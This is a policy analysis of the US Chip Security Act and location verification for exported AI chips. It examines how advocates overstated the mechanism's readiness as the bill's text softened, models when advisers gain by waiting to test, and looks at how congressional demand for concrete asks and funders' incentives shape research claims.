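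The changes in November were political, not technical. The Democrats won control of the next Congress, and news broke about Nvidia. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that sponsors of all three bills used the news to call for their inclusion in the NDAA. Foster wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The newspaper said the Senate version already contained all three bills, although Kasanmascheff described the export ban, as of 23 November, as only a proposed amendment. The White House was giving lawmakers technical comments without endorsing the measures.

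The defence bill could also get the measures past a reluctant president. In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

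Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the chip bills to the defense bill, and Scott's was the last approval they needed. Her sources said the bills had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and it still needed a vote in both chambers and the president's signature.

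About 19 months passed between the bill's introduction and Scott's approval. Legislative windows are short, but the time between them can be long enough to test a mechanism. Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence during this wait, but nobody published a serious attempt to defeat the pings.

### A bill that needed no new technology

The GAIN AI Act shows that readiness isn't enough to get a measure through. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana championed the bill, which would have required chip companies to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. It only set the order of sales, so it didn't depend on a prototype. It had supporters in both parties, but Congress took it out of the defence bill for fiscal 2026, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. Eastland describes a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House.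 Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

A year later Banks returned with the AI Overwatch Act, which in its latest form would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It is arguably harsher than the measure Nvidia had defeated, and congressional leaders approved both it and the Chip Security Act for the defence bill. The main difference was Nvidia's standing in Washington. If politics decides the outcome to this extent, advisers may gain less than they expect from a firm claim about technology.

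A claim of readiness may be needed to answer the objection that a mechanism is untested, even if it cannot get a bill passed by itself. Opponents of the Chip Security Act raised that objection about tracking, while opponents of the GAIN AI Act had to oppose it on other grounds because they couldn't call it infeasible.

### The text softened while the message stayed firm

The original bill, archived in full as AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that six months was too short for any major change to a chip's design. It also pointed out that the network of trusted servers the scheme would need did not exist.

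Later drafts dealt with much of this. The 15 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the time to a year, ruled out any mandate for location hardware, and added alternatives to pings, such as data centre inspections. In March 2026 the committee dropped the specific requirement for location verification and asked instead for reliable evidence that a chip had not been diverted. Rehman (2026) quotes that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and notes that Commerce would choose among about four methods, including pings. A further draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), put a study before the mandate.

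| Version | Deadline for the main duty | What it requires | Accepted methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Chips "secured by" mechanisms that implement location verification | Inspections or inventories, company certifications, pings, or another method that Commerce accepts |
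| August 2025 amendment | One year | A mechanism that "permits" location verification | As in July |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | Reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable | Commerce chooses; inspections and pings are both options |
| June 2026 amendment | One year, with a study due after 210 days | The same verification, as far as the study's recommendations support it | Inspections or inventories, company attestations, pings, or other methods |
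| December 2026, as Eastland reported it | Not reported | A mechanism that can prevent diversion | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |

All the drafts from May 2025 to June 2026 kept the condition that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. This hedge means Commerce would not have to impose a technique that was not feasible by then. Other duties weakened too. The original bill called for an assessment after one year and said that, within two years of that assessment, the department "shall" require any improved mechanisms it found appropriate. The committee's version moved the assessment to two years and said that the department "may" act on it. The June amendment also made the rule on reporting suspected diversion optional, though it had been compulsory in March.

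Supporters' descriptions of the bill changed much less. On the day before the committee vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) told members that the bill would require advanced chips "to have location verification mechanisms before export". The same alert lists an annual study of foreign competitors that appeared only in later drafts, so FDD Action was not relying only on the first draft. After the vote, the House Select Committee on China also presented location verification as a key provision, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the same text did not force companies to install location tracking. In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren still described the measure as tagging every chip that leaves the country.

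These are claims about what the bill does, and someone could misdescribe the bill while judging the technology correctly. But the firm description implies that the mechanism is ready, because it makes no sense to require a feature before export if the feature doesn't exist. Supporters may also have expected Commerce to choose pings, or have used the best-known part of the bill as shorthand for the rest.

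The softer text arguably fits the evidence better, because it lets Commerce send inspectors if smugglers learn to cheat the pings. But this flexibility also means that a member who thought they were voting for tracking might get a signed certificate from a company instead.

### When it pays to wait for a test

A small model shows why an adviser with good intentions might still drop the hedges. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that a mechanism has a 0.6 probability of working once it is law. It is worth 10 if it works and costs 5 if it fails, because it burdens exporters and gives a false sense of security. Enacting it is then worth, on average:

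0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4

The measure has a 20% chance of passing if the adviser states the uncertainty, and a 50% chance if they say firmly that the mechanism is ready.

Hedged claim now: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

Firm claim now: 0.5 × 4 = 2.0

The firm claim is worth two and a half times as much, although the adviser knows no more about the mechanism. They could also wait, test it, and propose it at the next window only if it passes. Suppose that the test is always right and that a mechanism which has passed it has a 0.5 chance of enactment. If *w* is the chance that another window opens, waiting is worth:

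*w* × 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3*w*

Waiting beats the firm claim only when 3*w* is greater than 2, meaning the chance of another window is above two thirds. It beats the hedged claim when *w* is above about 0.27. Between these two values, an adviser who refuses to overstate should wait where one willing to overstate would press ahead. At a 50% chance of another window, for instance, waiting is worth 1.5, which is more than the hedged claim and less than the firm one.

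The result depends heavily on how much is lost if the law fails. If the loss is 10 instead of 5, the firm claim is worth only 1.0 and waiting wins whenever *w* is above one third. CSIS gives a reason to take this loss seriously. It says the backlash against the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encryption to which the government would hold the keys, led foreign firms to sell alternatives by advertising their privacy. But if Commerce can easily replace a failed method with inspections, the loss might be only 1. The firm claim is then worth 2.8, and waiting wins only if another window is almost certain. The softer bill therefore strengthened the case for acting at once, because it reduced the loss from failure.

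The model leaves out the influence an adviser would lose if the firm claim proved false. Its weakest numerical assumption is that a firm claim more than doubles the chance of passage. The history of the GAIN AI Act suggests that the true effect could be much smaller.

Another choice is to use the present window to pass a law that makes the mandate depend on a test. Huizenga's June amendment comes close. Commerce would begin an assessment on the day of enactment, report within 210 days on which mechanisms were feasible and effective, and then impose them only as far as its report supported them. If the assessment always caught a bad mechanism, such a law would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 once passed, against 4 for the unconditional one. Its expected value would then be higher than that of the firm claim if its chance of passing was above one third, and it would not need a second window.

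This is the most attractive option in the model, and an adviser can argue for it without claiming anything untrue. But it assumes that officials would run the assessment well. Seven months is a short time to attack a new security system, and a department that disliked the policy could write a discouraging report. The amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they would hurt American competitiveness and certain other conditions hold. Supporters who distrust the department might therefore reasonably prefer a firm mandate.

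### Short AI timelines as a reason for haste

Some advocates expect AI systems powerful enough to be catastrophic to arrive within a few years. For them, a later legislative window is useful only if it opens before then. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill and disclaims any legal experience, complains that some of its deadlines are "longer than my AI timelines". Rehman comments "I don't know if we'd survive" about a one-year deadline that would bring in basic security mechanisms around December 2027.

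In the model this belief lowers *w*. Suppose an adviser sees an 80% chance of another window within two years. This is above two thirds, so they should wait and test. If they also think there is a 40% chance that powerful AI will arrive first and make the law useless, and treat the two questions as independent, the chance of a window that comes in time is:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If there is even a 17% chance that waiting would be too late, advisers should reverse their decision and firmly claim that the mechanism is ready. Two advisers who agree completely about the mechanism could therefore give Congress different advice because they disagree about the future of AI, and a legislator would not hear that this was the reason.

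For people who expect powerful AI soon, the benefit of acting now is also smaller, because a law passed today takes time to work and may come too late. They should also expect less time to repair a bad law. If this raises the harm of failure from 5 to 10, waiting is better above one third, so 0.48 is enough again. Short timelines are a better reason to want a working mechanism quickly than to present an untested one as working.

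Rehman's post does not overstate readiness. Rehman asks for faster deadlines and tougher inspections, arguing that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The post is evidence that at least one supporter connects short timelines with haste, but it cannot establish that this belief explains the confident claims of 2025. The people who made those claims mostly spoke about smuggling and competition with China.

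### Whether windows come back

The strongest reason to wait is that Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for the last half century, as Eastland notes, so an adviser who misses one can work towards the next. Supporters of the Chip Security Act tried to use the defence bill in both 2025 and 2026, and Banks returned with a new measure after only a year. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January 2027, has said he strongly supports the chip restrictions. So in late 2026, advocates had unusually good reason to expect another chance if this one failed.

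An agency can sometimes act without waiting for a legislative window. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Kasanmascheff describes the rule as in force while Congress was still negotiating.

The defence bill comes up every year, but it doesn't necessarily open a legislative window each time. The 2025 bill became law without the GAIN AI Act, and nobody could have scheduled the votes of November 2026 or a scandal at Nvidia. Two years of defence bills, with one failure and one probable success, are far too few to tell whether the chance of another window is above two thirds.

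Advisers who rush may also use up the window on a poor law. Kingdon observed that attention moves elsewhere once people think they have dealt with a problem, and an amendment needs its own sponsors, votes and political moment. A company that has already paid to comply with one method will have a reason to resist another. This objection is serious for a bill that names a single technique, but much weaker if the bill lets officials change the method by regulation. Even then, officials can only improve the parts that Congress left open. If the final act allowed company certificates and they turned out to be worthless, Commerce could require something better but would not have to.

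## How the demand for a concrete ask changes a research finding

An adviser who wants to use a legislative window needs a concrete ask that Congress can act on, which names who should do what, by when and under which legal authority. Research on chip governance seldom takes that form. A typical finding is that a mechanism looks feasible if certain conditions hold, and somebody has to turn this into a duty for a named official.

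### From a finding to a duty

The 2024 IAPS paper and the first Chip Security Act show the same mechanism first as a research finding and then as a concrete ask, though the bill's drafters may never have read the paper. IAPS had concluded only that the mechanism seemed feasible, with questions still open, such as how the chips would store and use their keys.

Turning a research finding into a concrete ask starts with choosing one policy. Cotton's Senate bill calls for "location verification" without defining the term, which could mean finding a chip anywhere on earth or only showing that it is outside a restricted country.

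The drafter then has to decide who would enforce the rule. Cotton chose the Secretary of Commerce. The bill does not mention the landmark servers, so it leaves open who would own them.

The largest change comes when Cotton's bill imposes a duty, and "seemed feasible" becomes "shall require". IAPS had suggested experiments on the chips most at risk of diversion, but the bill covers every chip and computer in several export-control categories, whichever foreign country it goes to. Unlike a researcher, a drafter can't leave open how a chip must protect its key, and has to specify a method, drop the question, or hand it to an agency. The bill allows any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" mechanism, or physical security, and lets the Commerce Department choose.

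A bill that sets a deadline has to name a number, even if no engineer has supplied one. The 180-day deadline in Cotton's bill matched the best case in IAPS's estimate of how long a rollout would take. Legal authority is easier to specify, since it depends on existing law rather than on the state of the technology. The bill builds on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and would require licence holders to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

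Leaving a technical question to an agency does little harm if the legal duty takes effect only after the agency has answered it. Cotton's bill put the duty first, giving Commerce only 180 days to require location verification but a year to study how well further protections would resist tampering and what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale.

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment mostly corrected the order by putting a study before the rule. But it moved the estimate of what large-scale tampering would cost to a separate assessment, due two years after enactment and a year after the deadline for the final rule. The amendment does not require Commerce to examine tampering sooner, though Commerce could do so because its first report must recommend mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling".

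### Green-Lowe's case for drafting

Jason Green-Lowe made the fullest case for concrete asks in 2025, when he headed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group that has since closed. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series, he argued that most research on AI governance is too abstract to help anyone in politics.

His argument begins with the time that congressional staff have. He imagines a hard-working staff member who puts in 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy. Each area contains about 20 topics, of which AI is one, and each topic about 25 proposals:

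3,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 20 ÷ 25 = 1 hour per proposal per year

Interruptions reduce this to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. He describes the typical staff member as a recent political science graduate who has never tried to code. The figures are illustrative round numbers that nobody measured. But even if the true time were five times as long, the same person would have less than a day to judge whether a smuggler could copy a key out of a chip.

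Green-Lowe concludes that researchers should pick the proposal they think best, explain why, and preferably write it out as a bill. A paper that only sets out the advantages and drawbacks of several categories of policy, he argues, leaves the hardest work, choosing among them, to the people with the least time for it. He would replace the sentence that the government "could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location" with a recommendation that the Department of Energy hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of all H100 and A100 chips.

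He thinks drafting is easier than researchers fear. A useful bill can be three pages long, so it is easier to get comments on than an academic paper, and Congress has an Office of the Legislative Counsel to tidy the language. A white paper can also be specific enough without any statutory text. He praises a Federation of American Scientists proposal for an AI early-warning system because it gave a budget, a staffing estimate, a home for the new office and a step-by-step account of who would do what.

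The example of the three agents shows how much a specific request can achieve without new technology, since owners would report where their chips were and officials would read the reports. But Green-Lowe gives no workload to justify the number three and doesn't explain how the agents would catch an owner who lied. This isn't a serious fault, because he was illustrating a style of writing, and elsewhere he asks for numbers that are "well-justified". Still, a reader who saw the sentence in a briefing note might assume that someone had calculated the number.

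### What drafting brings to light

Drafting a bill can expose a weakness that would go unnoticed in a general paper. CAIP wrote a model bill to create a new federal office for AI safety, and people often asked which Cabinet department should run the office. CAIP's staff studied how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised, and spoke to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of Commerce that many people would have considered a natural host. They learned that NIST was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules, so CAIP concluded that Commerce would have to create a new regulatory office.

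Green-Lowe points out that a literature review would not have turned this up, because academic papers rarely record what NIST wants. His team found it because a bill has to name an office, and they could not name one. The blanks in Huizenga's August 2025 discussion draft were similarly useful because they at least showed readers what nobody had settled.

This is good evidence that drafting reveals administrative problems, but weaker evidence that it reveals technical ones. If a draft names the wrong department, that department objects, but a drafter can write "180 days" without anyone at a chip company complaining, at least until the bill is public. The gaps people find also depend on the questions they ask. CAIP's visitors and hosts kept asking about departments. If they had kept asking how a smuggler would cheat, the drafters would have had to find an answer to that too.

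Green-Lowe's remarks on the Chip Security Act show that a proposal can be ready as legislation before its technical details are settled. CAIP endorsed the bill, which already had an actor, a duty and a deadline. In the same series, he wrote that it was "not totally clear how the location verification would work". He listed whether chips should carry GPS locators among the details still to settle, and wrote that he knew of no paper with concrete estimates of what such features would cost or how long they would take, although IAPS had published a cost estimate for location verification the year before. Green-Lowe stated his doubts openly and so did not overstate the mechanism's readiness, but a member of Congress who saw only CAIP's name on a list of supporters would not have learned of them.

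### Specific and certain

A statement is specific if it includes who should do what and when, and certain if it leaves out the possibility of being wrong. It can be either one without the other, as four sentences about chips show.

| | Certain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Chip security mechanisms will improve compliance with export controls. | Chip security mechanisms may help to detect smuggling. |
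| Specific | Commerce should require location checks on every exported H100 within 180 days, and these will expose any chip moved to China. | Commerce should require location checks on every exported H100 within a year, unless a hired team can first fake a chip's location for less than the chip is worth. |

The sentences in the lower row are invented. Those in the upper row paraphrase two neighbouring clauses in the opening declarations of Cotton's bill, where the confident claim depends partly on the cautious one. If the mechanisms improve compliance, that will presumably be largely because exporters fear detection, and the bill states only that detection "may" improve.

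A legislator with half an hour needs a sentence from the lower row. Either sentence would do, since both give an official something to carry out. The hedge in the last sentence adds to the instructions, because it describes a test and a result that would stop the mandate. "Further research is needed" is a much less useful hedge, because it leaves out which research is needed, who should pay for it, and what finding would change the decision.

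People easily slide from demanding specific proposals to demanding confident ones. Statutory language makes this easy because it relies on "shall", which leaves no natural place for a probability. Precise numbers have a similar effect, since a deadline of 180 days sounds as if someone calculated it. Some advice to researchers also combines the two demands. Green-Lowe wants a white paper to contain concrete details and to take a stand or make a specific prediction. In the same few paragraphs, he objects to burying opinions in "maybe" and "could", which he thinks wastes a researcher's influence. A researcher who follows this advice in a hurry may remove the conditions a finding depends on along with the vague wording.

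Many American research groups are tax-exempt charities, which can do only a little lobbying. Green-Lowe reassures them that they may still argue for a position, quoting the legal rule that allows this if they give a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion. The risk of a stolen key is surely a pertinent fact about location verification, so a group relying on this rule can firmly recommend the mechanism but should also disclose that risk.

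### Ideas that fit a bill

Even if every researcher described their own mechanism accurately, legislators could end up with too favourable an impression of the field. Suppose that researchers are working on 20 mechanisms, of which 5 are ready for a pilot and 15 are not. Ready mechanisms are easier to write up as bills, so advocates manage it for 4 of the 5, but for only 3 of the 15 others. Legislators then see 7 proposals:

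share ready in the field: 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

share ready among the proposals legislators see: 4 ÷ 7 = 57%

A legislator who generalised from the seven would think compute governance was more than twice as advanced as it is, even though nobody had exaggerated. The numbers are made up, but the effect appears whenever readiness makes a proposal more likely to reach Congress in usable form.

This selection is partly good. One reader of Green-Lowe's series replied that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because some promising ones turn out to be impractical or harmful, and each stage should filter some out. Green-Lowe agreed that there should be more ideas than drafts, but objected to how much time researchers spent on the ideas.

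The format of a bill selects for fit with existing law as well as for merit. Location verification fits American law well because it attaches to an export, which the Commerce Department already regulates. A method for two rival states to check each other's training runs would need an agreement between them before any American official had a duty to perform, so it might stay out of Congress however well it worked. An untested mechanism can reach Congress if it attaches to something the law already covers. If legal fit had nothing to do with readiness, the proposals reaching Congress would on average be no readier than the rest, but each would still have section numbers and a deadline.

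Researchers who study policy proposals can also select for concreteness. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals for governing advanced AI systems, from industry, civil society, academia, a state legislature and Congress. It includes only proposals that "prescribe concrete policy actions", because their parts are easier to identify than those of general guidance. That reason is sensible, and the paper warns that the five do not represent their sectors. It also leaves out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of measures. This gap in the proposals is serious for chip mechanisms, because the order determines whether testing comes before a mandate.

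Their results also suggest that a recommendation can be specific without being certain. All five proposals recommended definite actions, but there was no consensus among them about which techniques would best reduce the risks. Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to first identify what a proposal assumes. An adviser could save them some of that work by listing the rejected mechanisms alongside the proposed one, with a line on what each still lacked.

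### What legislators and their staff ask for

The evidence about what legislators want comes mainly from people who were trying to persuade them, and none of it is a survey of staff. The most detailed account comes from the UK, where Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 members of the Westminster Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She also met with staff alone eight times.

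García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Members of Parliament had three to five staff each, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. The complaint she heard most was lack of time. This agrees with Green-Lowe's account, although García Martínez was also trying to persuade the people she met, and she met only those who agreed to see her.

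She also reports that one in three supported the campaign publicly when she gave them "a clear ask". This figure has limited relevance to chip mechanisms because the ask was to endorse a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction and that the most advanced systems need targeted regulation. The ask was clear enough for a member to agree on the spot, but it named no agency, deadline or technique. No comparison group received a vaguer request, so the one-third rate can't show how much the clarity contributed.

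Later results suggest that support may shrink as a request becomes more specific. ControlAI has since counted more than 110 British lawmakers in its coalition, while *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs, that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The comparison is rough because the coalition includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot co-sponsor an amendment in the House of Commons.

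Her advice on presentation explains one way conditions disappear. Parliamentarians have to defend their position to colleagues and constituents, so she recommends simple points they can repeat and warns against a pitch "dense with detail or technical complexity". The last sentence in the table of four would fail this test. An adviser could put the conditions in a written note and keep the spoken version short, but members repeat the spoken version.

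American evidence on the demand for drafts is more limited. An advocate who met congressional staff in 2023 to discuss AI risk recalled that many asked whether he had draft legislation and seemed to want a short version written like a bill. CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff over two years, by their own count, which gives Green-Lowe's impressions some weight, but he does not report how many offices asked for text or whether any asked about testing.

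Thomas Kalil worked in the White House for 16 years under Presidents Clinton and Obama, later as deputy director for policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Many visitors told him that their subject deserved more attention, but they did not always have an answer when he asked what the administration should do. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil describes an exercise he devised for them. He asked them to imagine that the president would call anyone on earth on their behalf, and to explain whom he should call and what he should ask for. A good answer has the form "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C", where A must be able and willing to act.

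In the Statecraft interview *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he added that advisers should work out which document would make or carry out the decision, and who has it on their screen. Officials sometimes spent a long time on workshops and clearances for a report, published it, and found that the problem remained. To avoid this, he made agreement easy, for instance by drafting the email he wanted his superior to send.

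So far this supports Green-Lowe. But Kalil also asks for evidence that action B would lead to goal C, and what the risks are. A bill has an obvious place for A and B, and Cotton's bill states its goals in the opening declarations. Bills have no place for the evidence that B would lead to C, so somebody has to ask for it separately. Kalil warns against pushing a solution "in the absence of reasonable evidence that it will work", and recommends small sums for new ideas, medium-sized grants to evaluate promising ones, and large grants only for those that pass a rigorous evaluation.

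Kalil is only one former official, and he served presidents rather than legislators, so he cannot speak for congressional staff. But his practice shows that a busy person can insist on a definite request without wanting the doubts removed. It also suggests what an adviser might ask for when a mechanism is still a prototype. Kalil's team worked with Congress on a law that let every federal agency offer prizes of up to $50 million. An adviser could have asked the Commerce Department to use that law to offer a prize to the first team that faked the location of an H100, with a closing date before the next defence bill. The adviser would then have specified an actor, an action, a deadline and a legal authority without claiming that the mechanism is secure.

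## What funders reward

Most research on compute governance needs funding, and much of it comes from a few philanthropic organizations. If these funders prefer mechanisms that sound close to deployment, researchers have a financial reason to describe their work that way, regardless of what Congress wants to hear.

### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends grants for its partner organisation, Good Ventures, and more than 20 other donors to make, according to its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. As Open Philanthropy, it recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs at IAPS, the think tank behind the 2024 paper on location verification. It also supported a project to find out why companies fail to comply with chip export controls, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, announced in *IST Launching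 AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a small group of donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds in 2026. In 2024 it devoted one round to "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A flexHEG would be a secure processor that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with an AI chip and checks the chip's work against rules that several parties could agree on and update.

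The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the results. Tallinn provided $2.7 million of the $4.1 million total. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on AI risk, added $1 million, and the donor Blake Borgeson added $0.4 million. About three quarters of the recommended money was for three companies, and nearly all the rest was for universities and research institutes. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm later called location verification "proven technology", was recommended for $22,000, about 0.5% of the total.

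Longview Philanthropy advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million. Longview also saw a possible role for government money. It invited applicants to work out what a larger programme on tamper resistance would need, and gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an example of who might run one.

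### What applicants had to promise

All three funders wanted applicants to explain how their work would make a difference, but they also offered money to people who might find that a mechanism did not work.

| Call | Usual or total funding | What applicants had to offer | Sceptical work it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $1–4 million in total | Clear delivery dates and conditions for success, with prototypes in 12 months as the general aim | Stress tests, and challenges to the design's assumptions |
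| Longview Philanthropy, 2025 | $2–10 million in total | A mechanism for current Nvidia chips, preferably usable within one to five years, and a plan to influence industry | Attacks on new and existing mechanisms |
| Coefficient Giving, closed January 2026 | $200,000–$2 million a year for a first grant | A plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, and usually a track record | Arguments that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise" |

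The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) used NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from one to nine. The Fund (SFF) expected components to start at levels two to four and wanted them to reach six or seven, which means going roughly from an idea or a laboratory part to a prototype working in realistic conditions. SFF offered to pay extra for early completion, which it called "trading money for speed". It also hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade people, by "bolstering the belief that the successful implementation of AI governance is feasible". A failed prototype would be less useful for persuading people, even if engineers learned a lot from it.

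Longview's most specific request was for a location verification prototype accurate to about 100–500 km, with strong protection against spoofing, as a step towards technology that "could immediately be deployed at scale". The best example at the time was the H100 demonstration, a laboratory prototype, so an applicant had to start from the second step of the five-step scale and describe a route to the fourth.

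A grant applicant who promises to reach a step toward deployment hasn't overstated a mechanism's readiness. But the proposal still describes deployment as imminent, and the applicant may reuse its language when a congressional office asks for a briefing.

### How the money could inflate a claim

Funders choose between projects before anyone has done the work, so applicants have to forecast their results. They also have to be brief. Longview asked for expressions of interest of no more than 300 words, and both Longview and Coefficient Giving advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the first form. In 300 words, listing untested assumptions leaves less room for reasons to fund the project. However, Longview told applicants they didn't need a finished plan and offered to help promising applicants develop theirs.

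Even honest forecasts can produce an optimistic set of funded projects. Imagine six equally good teams whose mechanisms will each take four years to deploy. They estimate 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 years, so on average they are right. A funder who accepts only proposals that promise deployment within three years will pick the first two:

average promise of the funded teams: (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 years

The funded teams will be a year and a half late on average, although none of them exaggerated. A five-year limit like Longview's would do much less damage because it would admit five of the six teams, whose promises average 3.6 years. These numbers are invented, but the effect grows as a funder becomes stricter about speed.

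Once a team has a grant, it needs evidence to win the next one. Coefficient Giving usually funds a new project for one or two years and considers renewal "after we have more evidence of project success". Suppose one researcher spends those years studying whether a smuggler could copy a chip's key and concludes that it depends on the chip, while another promotes a chip-tracking bill. The researcher who promoted the bill can show a funder co-sponsors, citations and a committee vote. The other has a technical report that few people outside the field can judge.

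CAIP, the advocacy group that Green-Lowe ran, had many countable results. It had held about 400 meetings with congressional staff and endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors had quoted it in their press releases. But a former staff member who listed these results also wrote that nobody really knew whether CAIP's work had made a difference.

None of the three calls defines success as a bill or a citation. SFF was willing to accept "a critique and revision of an existing design" as a finished product. A think tank can also win attention with an open question, as CSET did for its report on location verification. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduced the report by asking how viable and costly the methods were and how much they would help national security. The incentive to present mechanisms as ready is plausible, but it depends on how programme officers interpret "success",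 and they haven't published their reasons for renewing or refusing grants.

### What academics admitted about their own applications

The closest direct evidence comes from universities. Britain's public research councils began asking applicants in 2009 for a "pathways to impact" statement predicting how their research would benefit people outside academia, according to Times Higher Education. The Australian Research Council introduced a similar requirement.

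*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) reports on interviews with 50 senior academics at two research-intensive universities, one in the UK and one in Australia. The interviewees came from the sciences, social sciences and humanities. They had written impact statements for funding proposals, and some had also reviewed other people's.

Many of the academics Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed saw exaggeration as a normal part of applying for funding. Their article in The Conversation, *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, quotes descriptions of impact forecasts as "charades" and "made up stories". A British professor said of over-claiming, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." An Australian professor said that any academic who had never embellished an application would be in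 trouble with their head of department. Many interviewees wanted their research to benefit the public but objected to how funders made them predict that benefit.

These are frank admissions, and people rarely invent stories that make them look bad. But interviews with 50 people at two elite universities cannot show how common the practice is, and the study did not compare forecasts with what later happened. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (Chubb, 2021) argues that the requirement encouraged intellectual vices when it was new. It also relies on interviews with British and Australian academics, so it adds little evidence of how widespread the problem was.

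The finding applies only partly to think tanks. The academics felt the most pressure when their research had no obvious use, as in theoretical physics or literary theory. Someone who studies chip smuggling doesn't have to invent a use for the work. But policy impact is usually a think tank's main purpose, and its staff may lose their jobs if a grant ends, whereas a senior academic's post rarely depends on a single application. Programme officers who specialise in AI may be better than a general panel at spotting an inflated forecast. However, if they discount every forecast because they assume applicants exaggerate, an honest applicant will look worse than the others.

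The audience also differs, since the academics exaggerated future benefits to funders, whereas overstated readiness misleads lawmakers about the present. But a study described by Medical Xpress (2023) suggests that the language of grant applications can spread to research articles. It tracked 139 promotional adjectives, such as "revolutionary", over 36 years. Their growing use in articles closely followed their growing use in applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder of medical research. The researchers thought that applicants' choice of words had affected how they later presented their findings. The two trends could also have risen together for a shared reason, such as a general fashion for more excited prose.

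### Evidence that funders also pay for doubt

Longview's call was more cautious about location verification than much of what politicians and campaigners told the public. In the spring of 2025, while Foster was describing the technology as readily available, Longview wrote that the existing prototype relied on an ordinary processor that the owner might control, and that somebody still had to assess whether an attacker could extract the key. Longview also wrote that openly hostile states "likely cannot be prevented" from tampering successfully. It expected the mechanisms to be most useful against people who would cheat only if they thought they could get away with it.

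It offered to pay for attacks by a dedicated team, through a closed competition for vetted experts, or through an open competition. The attackers were to find weaknesses or show convincingly that there were none, in a way people without technical training could follow. Their findings would be close to the evidence that Congress lacked.

Coefficient Giving judged applicants partly on whether they had identified serious ways their projects could fail. It also valued "reasoning transparency", which means showing what a conclusion rests on and how sure one is. IAPS, one of its grantees, wrote the cautious 2024 paper that listed so many open questions, which counts against the idea that this funding rewards confidence.

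An offer to fund sceptical work is weaker evidence than a grant. By late 2026, about a year and a half after Longview offered to pay for a serious attempt to defeat the pings, nobody had published one. Suitable teams may not have applied, Longview may have preferred other proposals, or a team may have tried and kept its results private. Longview seems to publish only some of its grants, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

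### More researchers than advocates

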